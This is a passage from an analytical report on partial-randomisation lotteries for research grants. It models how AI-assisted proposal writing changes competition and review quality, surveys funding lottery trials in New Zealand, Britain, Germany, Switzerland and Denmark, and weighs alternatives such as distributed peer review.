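In the contest model, making proposals quicker to write with AI doesn't solve this problem. If AI halves the difficulty of writing for everyone, both g(v) and g(v\*) halve, so the loss stays the same. Applicants spend the same amount of time and produce stronger proposals. The same is true in the model's general equation, where reviewers make mistakes. In the earlier example, competition also used up the whole saving, through extra applications.

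Gross and Bergstrom offer some evidence that effort behaves this way. In 2014 Australia's medical research council halved the length of its main application form, and researchers then spent more time on their applications. In 2012 two divisions of the NSF switched to short preliminary proposals and one deadline a year, which hardly reduced applicants' total workload. These are two anecdotes, and neither involves AI.

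AI could even increase the waste if it helps people with weak ideas more than people with good ones. If all ideas became equally easy to write up, the ratio g(v)/g(v\*) would rise to 1, and every winner would have to spend as much as the weakest winner does now. In the example above, the lottery would still do better, but the net gain per grant would fall from 0.15 to 0.08 in the competition and from 0.24 to 0.14 in the lottery.

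This race may end sooner than the model predicts. Once every proposal is so polished that reviewers notice no further improvement, more time with an AI tool brings no advantage. Applicants would then compete on pilot data and partners. These take time too, but some of that work is useful research, so less of the time is wasted.

If writing time falls, the case for lottery-first will depend less on saving applicants' time and more on saving reviewers' time. Suppose a call attracts 1,000 applicants and the funder draws a third of them to write full proposals. The draw saves the other applicants about 20,000 days if a proposal takes 30 days to write, but about 2,000 if it takes 3. Reviewers save about 1,500 days in both cases, assuming three reviews per proposal and six hours per review. A threshold lottery saves reviewers only the panel's discussion of close cases, because they still read every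 proposal.

### What the draw costs in quality

We can use the model of review scores to estimate how much merit funders would give up for these benefits. In the base example, with three reviews per proposal and 10% of proposals funded, ranking gives the funded proposals an average merit of 1.22 at the reliability of 0.24 that Yusuf reported.

Suppose the funder instead picks one in three proposals at random from the top 30%. The top 30% of scores average 1.159 standard deviations above the mean, so these proposals have an average merit of 0.70 × 1.159, or 0.81. A random third of them has the same expected average, so the lottery lowers the expected merit of funded proposals by 0.41.

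If AI makes proposals harder to tell apart and cuts the reliability of a single review to 0.10, the average of three reviews correlates with merit at only 0.50. Ranking then gives 0.88 and the lottery gives 0.58, so the loss in quality from using a lottery shrinks to 0.30, but only because the scores are less informative. In both cases the lottery gives up about a third of what ranking gains over pure chance. The loss would disappear only if scores carried no information.

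| Design, with 10% of applicants funded | Average merit, reliability 0.24 | Average merit, reliability 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| Fund the top 8%, draw half of the next 4% | 1.22 | 0.87 |
| Draw one in three from the top 30% | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Lottery-first: draw a third of applicants, fund the best 30% of these | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| The same, with nine reviews per proposal | 1.00 | 0.82 |
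| Draw from the whole pool | 0 | 0 |

A narrow draw at the funding line lowers quality by less than 0.01, as expected when applicants are nearly tied. It also changes little, because it affects only one applicant in 25.

Lottery-first gives the same average quality as drawing after review, because chance removes two-thirds of the applicants either way, but it needs only a third of the reviews. If the funder uses the saved time to get nine reviews per proposal, as Luebber and colleagues also suggest, average merit rises to 1.00, and at the lower reliability it comes within 0.06 of ranking. A funder short of reviewers, with proposals that are hard to tell apart, would therefore lose little by holding the draw first. A harsher draw lowers quality much more. With the German foundation's numbers, the model gives 0.77 for lottery-first and 1.62 for ranking all 5,792 eligible applicants with three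 reviews each, though many of them would not have written a full proposal.

The Swiss method can lower quality much more than the narrow draw in the table, because its draw grows as the scores become less certain. In the Swiss foundation's main grant scheme, nine panel members scored nearly every proposal and agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.82 to 0.85, so only 3.7% of proposals entered the draw. With three reviews per proposal, as in the base example, the same 50% rule would put roughly a third of all applicants into the draw and lower the average merit to about 0.98. At a reliability of 0.10, more than half would enter and the average would fall to about 0.46, compared with 0.58 from a draw among the top 30%. A funder that copies the Swiss rule with fewer or less reliable reviews needs to cap the size of the draw.

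If panel members agree more because they rely on similar AI tools and so make the same errors, the ranges will narrow and the funder will draw lots for fewer proposals, even though its scores have become less accurate.

### Why a fixed threshold fails when scores rise

A threshold lottery works only if the threshold excludes a good share of proposals, and the threshold for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships no longer does.

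Suppose a funder gets three reviews of each proposal, as in the base example, and draws lots among all the proposals that pass. If 80% pass, as in the earlier fellowship calls, the funded projects have an average merit of 0.24. If 95% pass, as in the latest call that Bulla and Mikula analysed, the average is 0.08, almost the same as in a draw over the whole pool, even though reviewers have read and scored every proposal.

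These figures compare the funded projects with the average application. If AI had helped all applicants plan better projects, the average application would be better, and a draw among the applications would do less harm than one would infer from the 0.08 figure. But the funder would still have collected three reviews per proposal and made almost no use of them.

Funders can avoid this by tying the size of the pool to the budget, as Fang and Casadevall proposed, for example by admitting three proposals for every grant. Higher scores then don't enlarge the pool. The cutoff is still arbitrary when scores are bunched, but an applicant who just misses it loses a one-in-three chance of a grant rather than the grant itself.

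### How much to leave to chance

If ranking always gives the highest average merit, it is not obvious why a funder should draw lots. Goldberg and colleagues prove that a funder that knows exactly how its reviewers' errors arise cannot improve its expected result by randomising. A lottery's expected result is an average over the selections it might make, so it cannot be higher than the expected result of the best selection.

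Their argument for randomising starts from a funder that doesn't know how the errors arise and has only a range for each proposal, such as its lowest and highest reviewer scores. If two ranges overlap, the funder cannot say which proposal is better. Suppose it has one grant for two such proposals. If it picks one, it may miss the better one entirely. Tossing a coin protects it against that worst case by giving it a 50% chance of funding the better proposal, whichever that is.

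The MERIT algorithm extends this to a whole call. It chooses the odds that maximise the expected number of truly best proposals funded in the worst case the ranges allow. It also never funds a proposal while rejecting one whose range lies entirely above it. An ordinary threshold lottery can reject the stronger proposal in such a pair and fund the weaker, because it gives a brilliant proposal the same chance as a barely adequate one.

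MERIT randomises more when the funder assumes more uncertainty. On the Swiss foundation's 2020 data, it put 3.4% of proposals into the draw, about as many as the Swiss method. When Goldberg and colleagues assumed that panel members who had not scored a proposal could have given it any score, the share rose to 27%. In simulations where the Swiss model of reviewer errors was correct, MERIT did about as well as ranking.

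In lotteries with sharp boundaries, a small change can also greatly alter a proposal's chances. When Goldberg and colleagues reran the Swiss method on the 2020 data with money for 90 grants instead of 89, some proposals' chances fell from 75% to 52%, because the extra grant moved the funding line and changed who was in the draw. A later paper by Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026), found a similar problem with single reviews. It simulated lotteries for talks at two machine-learning conferences, where reviewers score papers from 1 to 10. Changing one review by one point could change a paper's chance by more than 30 percentage points under both MERIT and the Swiss method. Funders adopt lotteries partly so that such small differences matter less.

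The 2026 paper proposes a lottery in which a proposal's chance of winning rises steadily with its score. The weakest proposals have no chance, the strongest are certain to win, and those in between have a chance proportional to how far their scores lie above a minimum score. In one example with two grants and four proposals, the chances are 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%. The funder chooses how steeply the chances rise, from nearly flat, which is close to a pure lottery, to very steep, which is close to ranking.

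This design would save much of the quality that an equal draw loses. In the base example, average merit is 1.08 if the odds rise from zero at the edge of the top 30%, compared with 0.81 if everyone in the top 30% has the same chance. A proposal that would have barely won under ranking has about a 40% chance of funding. The drawback is that the funder must trust that a one-point difference in score means roughly the same thing everywhere on the scale.

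### Judgement, the best ideas and extra tickets

Many researchers object to lotteries on principle. In *Lottery proposals*, a column for a Dutch electronics magazine, Nauta (2026) argues that funders use lotteries because they do not want to choose, although judgement is "the foundation of science". To make the point, Nauta had an AI tool write a summary of a nonsensical project that would solve global warming and secure world peace. The tool took less than a second to write it.

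Three of the four designs keep expert judgement. Reviewers would presumably reject Nauta's project before a threshold or near-tie draw. Under lottery-first, it might win one of the 500 places in the draw, because staff check only formal criteria at that stage. It would then fail at review, so the harm would be one wasted place. Nauta's objection is stronger against a threshold that 95% of proposals pass, because the reviewers' judgement then hardly affects the outcome. Nauta also left a selection committee that withheld the applicants' track records, but that is an argument against anonymous review, which funders can use with or without a lottery.

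Casadevall and Fang expected this kind of resistance. They agreed that a major barrier to a lottery is political, because agencies are reluctant to admit that reviewers cannot reliably rank applications.

A more practical objection is that a lottery turns away the best ideas. In the base example, ranking funds about 78% of the projects whose true merit is in the top 1%, while an equal draw from the top 30% funds about 32%. If a few exceptional projects account for most of the value of research, this loss matters more than the drop in average merit. In Wang's study of rejected conference papers, ranking also beat a random draw, by 6.6 to 10.7 citation percentile points. But Wang measured average citations rather than rare successes, and drew from all the rejected papers, whereas most funders draw only from good proposals.

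Fang and Casadevall reply that reviewers cannot recognise a breakthrough in advance. If so, ranking loses much of its advantage with exceptional projects, but a lottery does better only if reviewers underrate them. In the base example, reviewers would have to rate a project less than about one standard deviation above average for an equal draw to improve its chances. They may rate some very unusual ideas that low. For an exceptional project that reviewers do recognise, the draw adds a large risk with no benefit.

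A funder can reduce that risk by funding the strongest proposals without a draw. If it funds the top 5% this way and draws one in three from the next 15%, it supports about 71% of the top 1% of projects, and the average merit is 1.13. This keeps most of the advantage of ranking and still gives some chance to proposals that reviewers found good but not outstanding.

AI most strengthens the objection that lotteries reward whoever submits the most applications. Nauta points out that someone facing a lottery might as well have AI write many proposals and hope that a few get through. For example, a researcher with a project of average merit could submit ten versions of it, each scored by different reviewers, without anyone noticing that they are the same project.

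| Selection method | Chance with one version | Chance with ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, top 10% funded | 4% | 31% |
| Draw one in three from the top 30% | 8% | 55% |
| Draw one in ten from the whole pool | 10% | 65% |

Submitting more applications improves an applicant's chances under every method, because reviewers' errors make ranking partly random too. The gain is largest in a real lottery, where less depends on the quality of the project. Lottery-first is especially vulnerable to this, since entering takes only a short text and AI can write ten of those in a few minutes. The German foundation excludes very similar entries from the same group, but AI can also make ten entries look different.

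A lottery that is easy to enter therefore needs to limit how many times each person can enter, as well as check for similar texts. Fang and Casadevall proposed one application per researcher in each draw, long before AI could write applications. James Wilsdon of RoRI warns that funding systems will collapse unless funders find new ways to manage demand. A limit per person is among the easiest to enforce, because funders already know who is applying.

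Limiting entries per person doesn't stop new people from entering. More than 280,000 people were eligible for the German foundation's call, and only about one in 50 entered. In a lottery-first call, extra entries don't add to the reviewers' work, because the funder decides how many full proposals it will read, but they can lower quality. If entries to the lottery-first call in the base example doubled and the newcomers' projects were half a standard deviation weaker on average, the average merit of the funded projects would fall from 0.81 to about 0.60, because newcomers would win half the places in the draw.

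## What the lottery trials found

Funders have awarded some grants by lottery since 2013, which lets researchers test some predictions about lotteries. Applicants respond to lotteries, sometimes in large numbers. Researchers know much less about selection quality, because no funder appears to have published a comparison of the later results of projects chosen by lot and by rank.

### New Zealand: the effect of winning

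The Health Research Council of New Zealand uses a lottery to award its Explorer Grants, which pay NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000) for up to two years. The grants support health research that could transform a field but is too untested for the council's other schemes. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes how the lottery works.

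1. Applicants write six pages.
2. Three panel members read each application without knowing who wrote it. They vote yes or no on whether the idea is potentially transformative and whether it is viable.
3. An application with at least two yes votes enters the pool.
4. Staff give each application in the pool a random number in a spreadsheet and fund them in that order until the money runs out.

Chance decided fewer outcomes than one might expect. Between 2013 and 2019 the council received 394 applications. The panels rejected 308, and 56 of the remaining 86 received funding. In 2016 and 2018 the council could fund every application that passed the panels, so the lottery eliminated none.

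The lottery gave researchers a rare chance to measure how a grant affects the person who wins it. Winners normally differ from losers because reviewers thought them better, but everyone in this pool had passed the same panel and chance alone decided who won. The Dutch study of narrow winners could only approximate this random selection.

In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) followed 88 New Zealand researchers for an average of 3.8 years. They divided the winners' rate of publication or citation by the losers' rate, so a rate ratio of 1 means no difference.

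| Outcome | Rate ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.39 |
| Citations | 1.06 | 0.79 to 1.43 |

The best estimate is that winners published 5% less and received 6% more citations, but the true effect on publications could plausibly be anywhere from a drop of a third to a rise of more than a third. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, called the results "inconclusive" and the study a proof of concept, according to HERC, the health economics centre at the University of Oxford. The sample is small. Losers could also apply again or find money elsewhere, which would shrink any difference.

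This trial measures the effect of the funding, not how well a lottery selects projects. To measure selection, the council would have to choose some projects by rank and others by lot, then compare the two groups. Its panels only vote yes or no, so it has no ranking to use.

### The British Academy: who applies and who wins

The British Academy, the UK's national body for the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery to award its Small Research Grants of up to £10,000 since 2022. Fellows check whether each application meets a quality threshold, and a draw decides among those that do. Swain (2022) explained in *The British Academy is trialling a new, fairer method* that both applicants and assessors struggled to find time for the old procedure.

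Applications to the British Academy rose after it introduced the lottery. It assessed 1,702 in the first year, 32% more than the year before, according to its report *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023). The academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that by early 2025 it was receiving over 1,100 per round, compared with about 600 before the lottery.

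| | Before the lottery | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British researchers, share of applications | 13% | 19% |
| Asian or Asian British researchers, share of awards | 11% | 17% |
| Black or Black British researchers, share of applications | 3% | 4% |
| Black or Black British researchers, share of awards | 2% | 3% |
| Awards to independent researchers or institutions outside Oxford, Cambridge and London | 85% | 87% |

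The mix of winning institutions changed only slightly. Some awards went to universities that had rarely or never won one, such as Abertay and Northampton, but a funder that makes many more decisions at random is likely to pick some new universities anyway.

The ethnic mix of award holders changed more, mostly because the mix of applicants changed. If Asian applicants' success rate relative to everyone else's had stayed the same, the change in applicants alone would have raised their share of awards from 11% to about 16%, close to the 17% they received. Their share of awards is still slightly below their share of applications. The draw gives every entrant the same chance, so a lasting gap would have to arise when assessors apply the threshold.

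Earlier figures suggest that chances of winning changed too. *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports that, over four rounds, the share of applicants who were not white rose from 25% to 35%, and the share of winners from 19% to 34%. By the same calculation, the change in who applied explains only about half of the rise in winners. The two sets of figures cover different groups and rounds, so it is not clear how much the draw helped. Hetan Shah, the academy's chief executive, had not expected the effect on applications and thinks the lottery encouraged people who used to rule themselves out.

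Other things also changed in this period, such as OpenAI's release of ChatGPT less than three months after the academy announced its trial. To account for this, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, compare the small grants with the academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships. They estimate the lottery's effect by subtracting the change in fellowship applications from the change in small grant applications over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences.

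They found about 500 additional applicants a year. Applicant numbers rose in every demographic group they studied, both at the research-intensive Russell Group universities and at others. The number of Asian and British Asian applicants grew faster than the total, and the white share of applicants fell.

The comparison makes it unlikely that a general trend explains the growth. RoRI's survey of funders also found that applications for the academy's postdoctoral fellowships rose by 14% between 2022 and 2025, while applications for its small grants rose by about 70%, by the academy's count. But the method assumes that all the schemes would have grown at a similar rate without the lottery. AI may have increased applications more for a £10,000 grant, where writing is most of the work, than for a fellowship that fewer people are eligible for.

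A lottery could also attract weaker applicants, because it gives them better odds than a ranking does. At the academy, though, about 60% of applicants passed the threshold in each round, even as the number of applicants grew. If the newcomers had been much weaker, that share should have fallen, unless assessors became more lenient or applications became better written.

The academy has not published results on the research itself. SmartyGrants' *Grantmaking in the AI age* quotes the academy's Ken Emond, who co-wrote the difference-in-differences study, as saying it funded 27% of about 900 applications per round. In the model of review scores, with three reviews per application and the same 27% success rate, the average merit of funded applications is 0.45 for a draw among the best 60% and 0.85 for a ranking. That is a large loss in the model, although a funder may accept it for grants this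 small.

Whether the lottery saved assessors' time is also uncertain. Anna Vignoles, director of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps fund the scheme, says the lottery reduced the burden on reviewers. That is plausible, because deciding whether an application is good enough takes less time than ranking it. But applications rose from 600 to 1,100 per round, so total work falls only if assessors spend at least 45% less time on each one. The academy has not published how many hours they spend.

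In April 2025 the academy extended the trial to 2028. Its vice-president Margot Finn said that the grants last up to two years, so the original three-year trial was too short to collect long-term results. The academy has also begun using a lottery for the seed funding it gives early-career researchers.

### Germany: drawing lots before anyone writes a proposal

The German Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education ran Freiraum, a lottery-first call for new ideas in university teaching. Luebber and colleagues compared two lottery-first rounds with an earlier round that had no lottery.

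| | 2022, no lottery | 2023, lottery-first | 2024, lottery-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial applications | 600 full proposals | 4,918 short entries | 6,033 short entries |
| Applicants funded | 234 | 174 | 152 |
| Women's share of applicants | 40.8% | 44.7% | 45.1% |
| Women's share of those funded | 38.0% | 46.6% | 47.4% |

The study's summary reports a 10% increase in submissions by women and a 23% increase in funded projects led by women. Both figures are relative increases in women's share, averaged over the two lottery rounds. The number of women funded fell from about 89 in 2022 to about 72 in 2024 because the foundation supported fewer projects.

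The evidence that women's share rose is stronger for applicants than for winners. The 90% confidence interval for the rise in women's share of winners in 2024 is 0.8 to 17.8 percentage points. Luebber and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which assume in advance that the lottery could not reduce women's share. Under an ordinary two-tailed test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

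The more serious weakness is the comparison with 2022, an unusual competition in which the foundation accepted only the first 600 eligible proposals because it could not process more. It had planned to keep the call open from 18 January to 15 March, but reached the limit on 17 February, according to Times Higher Education's *German public funder trials first-come, first-served grant call* (2022). The foundation's science director, Evelyn Korn, argued that people who could move fast probably had a good idea ready. Kristin Eichhorn, a researcher who campaigns against insecure academic jobs, replied that the rule would help those who were already privileged and had time to work overnight.

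If Eichhorn is right, a race probably put off people with children or insecure contracts, and women more often than men. Any calmer procedure might then have raised women's share, with or without a lottery. The foundation also added a second expert reviewer for each proposal and cut the maximum grant from €625,000 to €400,000. Because there was only one round before the change, nobody can tell how much women's share varied from year to year.

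A short application may have encouraged more women to apply, which would explain the rise in their share of applicants from about 41% to 45%. The further rise among winners must have come from the review stage or from chance, since a random draw does not favour women.

The cost figures come from a simulation. Luebber and colleagues estimated that the 2024 round took €4.19 million worth of working time, about 8% of the €50 million budget. They estimated that an ordinary competition would have taken €13.13 million worth, which gives the saving of 68%. The foundation never ran that competition, so they simulated it from surveys in three steps.

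1. They asked people who had entered the draw how likely they would have been to write a full proposal straight away, and used the answers to simulate who would apply.
2. For each simulated applicant they drew the hours that a real applicant had reported. Applicants averaged 39 hours on a full proposal and their collaborators 33.
3. They added just under two hours for each expert review, valued all this time at €40 an hour and added the foundation's own costs.

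The estimated saving depends most on the first step, which implies roughly 4,000 full proposals for 150 grants. That is a success rate below 4%, and many people might not apply at such odds. If half as many had applied, the saving would be a little over a third. The estimate of hours is also uncertain, because only 82 of the 461 people who wrote full proposals responded to that survey.

The short entries also cost more than they appear to. Applicants said they spent about 6 hours on their 1,500 characters, and their collaborators almost 5 more. Over 6,033 entries, that comes to about €2.6 million, more than 60% of the cost of the whole round. The survey by Luebber and colleagues suggests that each additional entrant costs about €430, although they say that the number of applicants hardly affects the cost of lottery-first.

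Reviews made up only about 5% of the cost of the simulated competition and writing applications made up nearly all the rest, so most of the estimated saving would disappear if AI made writing much faster.

Luebber and colleagues could not judge the proposals' quality because they were not allowed to read them. Reviewers said the proposals were about as good as they had expected, averaging 46 on a scale from 0 (worse) to 100 (better). This suggests that the draw did not fill the pool with poor proposals, but it shows little about the good ones that lost.

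With only 461 proposals to consider, the selection committee could look closely at disagreements between reviewers. Stiftung Innovation in der Hochschullehre's own account, *Auswertung Freiraum 2025*, explains that two experts and a student each gave up to 6 points. The committee approved proposals with at least 14 points in total, as well as those with three scores of 4. Proposals with scores of 0, 6 and 6 had the same average as those with three 4s, but the committee examined them individually and approved some of them.

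### Volkswagen, Switzerland, Austria and Novo Nordisk

The Volkswagen Foundation, Germany's largest private research funder, used a lottery in its "Experiment!" programme for risky ideas in the natural and life sciences and engineering. From 2017 on, according to the foundation, staff shortlisted 80 to 120 applications per round, and two members of an expert jury assessed each one. The jury then chose the best 15 to 20, and the foundation drew further winners from all eligible applications.

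The jury and the draw chose from the same shortlist, so the Volkswagen Foundation can compare their choices. According to its article on the trial, the foundation planned to compare the results and quality of the completed projects, but it does not appear to have published that comparison. Its early conclusions are about the process. It argues that the draw spares reviewers from separating many equally strong proposals. However, DORA (2025), an organisation that campaigns for better research assessment, points out that the first selection by the foundation's programme directors took a lot of time because so many people applied.

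The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only among near ties, so its trial is mainly evidence that a small draw can work. Bieri, Roser and colleagues report in *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* (2021) that panels drew lots for 8 of 134 fellowship applications. Some panel members had reservations at first, but acceptance grew. The Austrian Science Fund has also used a lottery for unconventional research, but no evaluation of it appears to be public.

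The Danish Novo Nordisk Foundation designed the most informative trial. It covers several kinds of project grant that together make up about 10% of the foundation's research project funding, according to The Scientist's *A Randomized Approach to Awarding Grants*. Under the plan for 2022 to 2024 (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2022), committees sorted applications into clearly fundable ones, clearly unfundable ones and a grey zone between them. They then discussed the applications as usual and decided yes or no on each. Separately, a draw picked winners from the grey zone.

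The foundation therefore has two lists of winners from the same applications, one from the committee and one from the draw. If it funded both, it can compare projects that only the committee chose with projects that only the draw chose, a comparison no one could make in New Zealand. The foundation promised to evaluate the projects' impact, quality and diversity after the trial, but no results appear to be available yet.

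### How applicants respond to lotteries

The most detailed survey of people who have been through a lottery comes from New Zealand. Of the 126 Explorer Grant applicants who replied, 63% thought a lottery was acceptable for these grants and 25% did not. For other kinds of grant, 40% found it acceptable and 37% did not. Several respondents wanted the funder to fund outstanding applications directly and draw lots only among the rest.

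Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, 78% of winners supported the lottery, compared with 44% of those the panel had rejected. Winners were also more than twice as likely to reply. If every group had replied at the same rate, support among these applicants would have been about 50% instead of 55%. Support was higher among the 2019 applicants, who answered before they knew their results, with 37 out of 50 in favour.

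German applicants were more divided. The survey offered them a choice between a one-in-ten draw followed by a 40% chance at review and an ordinary competition with the same overall success rate of 4%. Just under 50% preferred the lottery and 48% the ordinary competition. The 94 reviewers who answered split 49 to 45. Among applicants, 84% preferred the lottery for the amount of work, but only 35% thought it fairer and 25% expected it to fund better projects.

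About 16% of the German applicants and 39% of the New Zealand applicants answered the surveys. Both surveys also missed researchers who disliked lotteries too much to apply. Support in the research community is probably lower than the surveys found, particularly for major grants.

Other evidence on attitudes is more favourable but less systematic. The Volkswagen Foundation's *High level of acceptance for project selection by lot* reports that the trial's evaluators found it widely accepted. Shah told Times Higher Education that early-career applicants to the British Academy felt more comfortable explaining a rejection, because they could tell their department that they had passed the quality test and lost the draw.

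A draw after review seems to save applicants little time, which counts against a common argument for lotteries. In the contest model, a lottery saves time because applicants have less reason to perfect their proposals. But 75% of the New Zealand applicants said the lottery made no difference to how long they spent, and only 16% said they spent less. The median was 10 days for a six-page application. Liu and colleagues suggest that applicants still worked hard because they first had to convince a panel. These results rely on applicants' recollections, and there was no comparison group.

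### What no trial has tested

In the talk *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment*, Barnett (2025) listed the top two questions from an exercise to set priorities for research on funding. One was whether a lottery would be fairer and more efficient without reducing quality. The trials have produced some evidence on fairness and efficiency, but almost none on quality.

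One reason is that the effect is hard to detect. In the base example, drawing one in three proposals from the top 30% lowers the average merit of funded projects by 0.41 standard deviations compared with ranking. Citations may correlate with merit at about 0.2, so the loss would appear as a difference of 0.08 standard deviations in citations. A funder would need about 2,300 projects chosen by lot and 2,300 chosen by rank to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, whereas New Zealand's lottery funded 56 projects in seven years.

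*Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* sketches a trial in a British programme that tests medical treatments. Some applications that reviewers rated fundable would go to a draw and others to the usual committee. Researchers would then compare how much health patients gained from each set of projects, in years of life adjusted for how healthy those years are. This measure would be closer than citations to what the funder wants. But the programme receives only several hundred applications a year and treatments take years to reach patients, so an answer would take a long time.

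None of the trials has yet reported long-term scientific results. The New Zealand study followed researchers for less than four years, and the British Academy will not finish its trial until 2028. Lotteries are partly meant to give unusual ideas a chance, and it may take a decade to see whether such ideas are valuable.

No funder has tested a broad lottery for large research grants. The British Academy's lottery grants are worth up to £10,000 and New Zealand's about £70,000, while the average competitive UKRI grant is about £500,000. Germany's lottery grants are worth up to €400,000, but they support teaching. In the Swiss foundation's main grant scheme, the draw affects only a few applications at the funding line.

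The case for a lottery is weaker for large grants because reviewing costs little relative to the size of the award. Suppose every proposal gets three two-hour reviews and one in five wins. Reviewers then spend 30 hours per grant awarded, worth £1,200 at £40 an hour. That is 12% of a £10,000 grant but only 0.24% of a £500,000 one. For the larger grant, even a small improvement in the choice of projects would justify that expense. UKRI seems cautious about lotteries. Its Natural Environment Research Council has run a small trial, and random allocation remains an option for the middle tier of proposals, but a lottery is not among the eight measures that Salmon describes.

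AI-written applications now make lotteries attractive, but this is the situation in which lotteries have been tested least. New Zealand's published figures on applications and attitudes end in 2019, and the Swiss results date from 2021 or earlier, so AI cannot have written those proposals. The later trials in Britain, Germany and Denmark overlap with the spread of AI tools, but none has reported how much of the text AI wrote or whether AI use changed who passed.

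The British Academy is best placed to find out, since it has data from before and after ChatGPT and its *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2025-2026* (2025) still described the scheme as a trial. About 40% of applicants still fell below its threshold in early 2025, so later pass rates could show whether the threshold is failing as the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships' threshold did.

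## Other ways to choose when proposals look alike

Drawing lots saves work because nobody has to decide which of two similar proposals is better. Funders can instead try to make better choices by collecting more opinions or looking for evidence outside the written proposal, or they can limit how many proposals they receive. These alternatives differ in cost and in which applicants they favour, and only a few give funders information that AI cannot easily produce.

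### Letting applicants review each other

In distributed peer review, everyone who applies to a call reviews some of the other applications. If applications double, so does the number of reviewers. UKRI's *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies* (2026) sets out the procedure for one call.

1. Each applicant team names up to two members as reviewers.
2. The team receives six to ten applications and has four weeks to score and comment on them.
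3. Moderators check the reviews and advise UKRI on which to exclude.
4. UKRI rejects the team's own application if its reviews are late without good reason, and may reject it if they are consistently poor.

Because applicants have a reason to mark their rivals down, UKRI splits the applications into two pools. Each team reviews only applications from the other pool, so its scores cannot affect its own ranking. No two teams review each other, and nobody reviews an application from their own institution.

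The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that runs experiments on research funding, tested the method on a fellowship call. Its *A year in metascience (2025)* (2025) reports that the time from deadline to decision was 53% to 65% shorter than in typical UKRI calls. UKRI took a median of 195 days to decide on applicant-led proposals in 2025-26 and wants to cut that to 90, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). If one fellowship call is a fair guide, the same percentage cut would bring the median down to between 68 and 92 days.

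In the pilot, the reliability of the average score rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. In the model of review scores, with 10% of proposals funded, this increase raises the average merit of the funded projects from 1.11 to 1.47. A review by a single applicant had a reliability of about 0.18, at the low end of the range for conventional reviewers.

*Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) compares the method with a panel. In 2024 the Volkswagen Foundation used both procedures on all 140 proposals submitted to a humanities and social science call. The 323 applicants and co-applicants each reviewed four or five proposals, and the foundation averaged each proposal's scores after dropping the highest and lowest. Separately, staff shortlisted 70 proposals for an eight-member panel, which reviewed them all and discussed 42.

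The applicants chose ten proposals and the panel chose eleven, but only three were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. The small overlap doesn't necessarily mean that applicants judge badly, because in the earlier example two separate sets of three reviewers would agree on only about a third of the winners.

The applicants' individual scores were very noisy. Differences between proposals explained only 8.9% of the variation, so a single review had a reliability of about 0.09 and the average of ten had a reliability of 0.49. Ten of these reviews were about as reliable as three from UKRI's usual reviewers. The wide mix of subjects may have made agreement harder.

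RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes* emphasises that each person spent about 60% less time reviewing. However, 323 people did the reviewing instead of eight, and the total time rose from 279 hours to 1,763, or from 25 hours per funded project to 176. But the foundation got its decisions in about six weeks instead of 13 or 14, and applicants received far more feedback.

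Requiring applicants to review each other's proposals may also discourage speculative applications. In the earlier example, 100 grants were each worth 200 working days to the winner, and AI cut the time to write a proposal from 30 days to 3, which raised applications from 667 to 6,667. If every applicant must also write eight reviews at six hours each, applying takes 9 days and stops being worthwhile at a success rate of 4.5%, or about 2,200 applications. Applicants still spend about 20,000 days, but two-thirds of that time goes into reviews that help the funder choose. The effect may be much weaker in practice. Volkswagen's applicants averaged 76 minutes per review, and submissions rose by 18% between its first and second rounds with this method.

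The extra work is hardest on people with little time, including, as UKRI acknowledges, early-career and part-time researchers. UKRI lets colleagues on the team review instead, which helps large teams more than small ones. But early-career researchers also gain a say in decisions that senior academics usually make. Among Volkswagen applicants who answered a survey, 83% of successful applicants and 60% of unsuccessful ones felt positive about taking part again, but only 51% overall rated their reviewers' expertise as good.

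All of these benefits depend on applicants writing the reviews themselves. UKRI lets applicants use AI to write their proposals, but they must then read about eight rival proposals without it. If many applicants had AI write their reviews, the reviews would share errors. Ten reviews would be about as informative as two independent ones if applicants used different models with errors as correlated as in Kohli's tests, and less informative if they all used the same model. Dropping the extreme scores does not remove a mistake that most reviewers make.

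UKRI can penalise applicants who act as reviewers more heavily than ordinary reviewers, because it can reject their own applications. However, its moderators look for signs such as scores without justification, and AI can easily write a plausible one. Neither trial's published results show how often applicants used AI this way. The Volkswagen Foundation expects the method to improve selected types of funding but not to replace panels completely.

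### Interviews, track records and block grants

More reviews don't help if AI has made the proposals alike. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon therefore want funders to rely less on written proposals and more on the research performance of applicants and their teams, according to Academica's *Adapting research grant applications to reduce applicant agentic AI use*. They suggest that AI could build a profile of each applicant from several perspectives, RoRI reports. Funders could then shortlist people whose record matches the claims in their application, or use AI to look for signs of novelty and potential impact.

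An applicant's track record contains evidence that a chatbot cannot quickly add to a proposal, such as ten years of running a difficult experiment. Panels also seem to find track records easier to judge. In the Dutch experiment on proposal texts, panellists agreed more about applicants' CVs than about the quality of their proposed research. But AI also makes papers quicker to write, and the Australian Academy of Science warns that publication metrics could become less reliable.

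The main objection is that past success is partly luck, as the Dutch study of narrow winners suggested. If that luck raised some applicants' scores as much as bias did in the earlier example, they would win about 1.7 times as often as equally good rivals, and the winners would enter the next call with even better profiles. Rees and Wilsdon themselves warn against concentrating money on people who have already succeeded and against disadvantaging early-career researchers and emerging fields.

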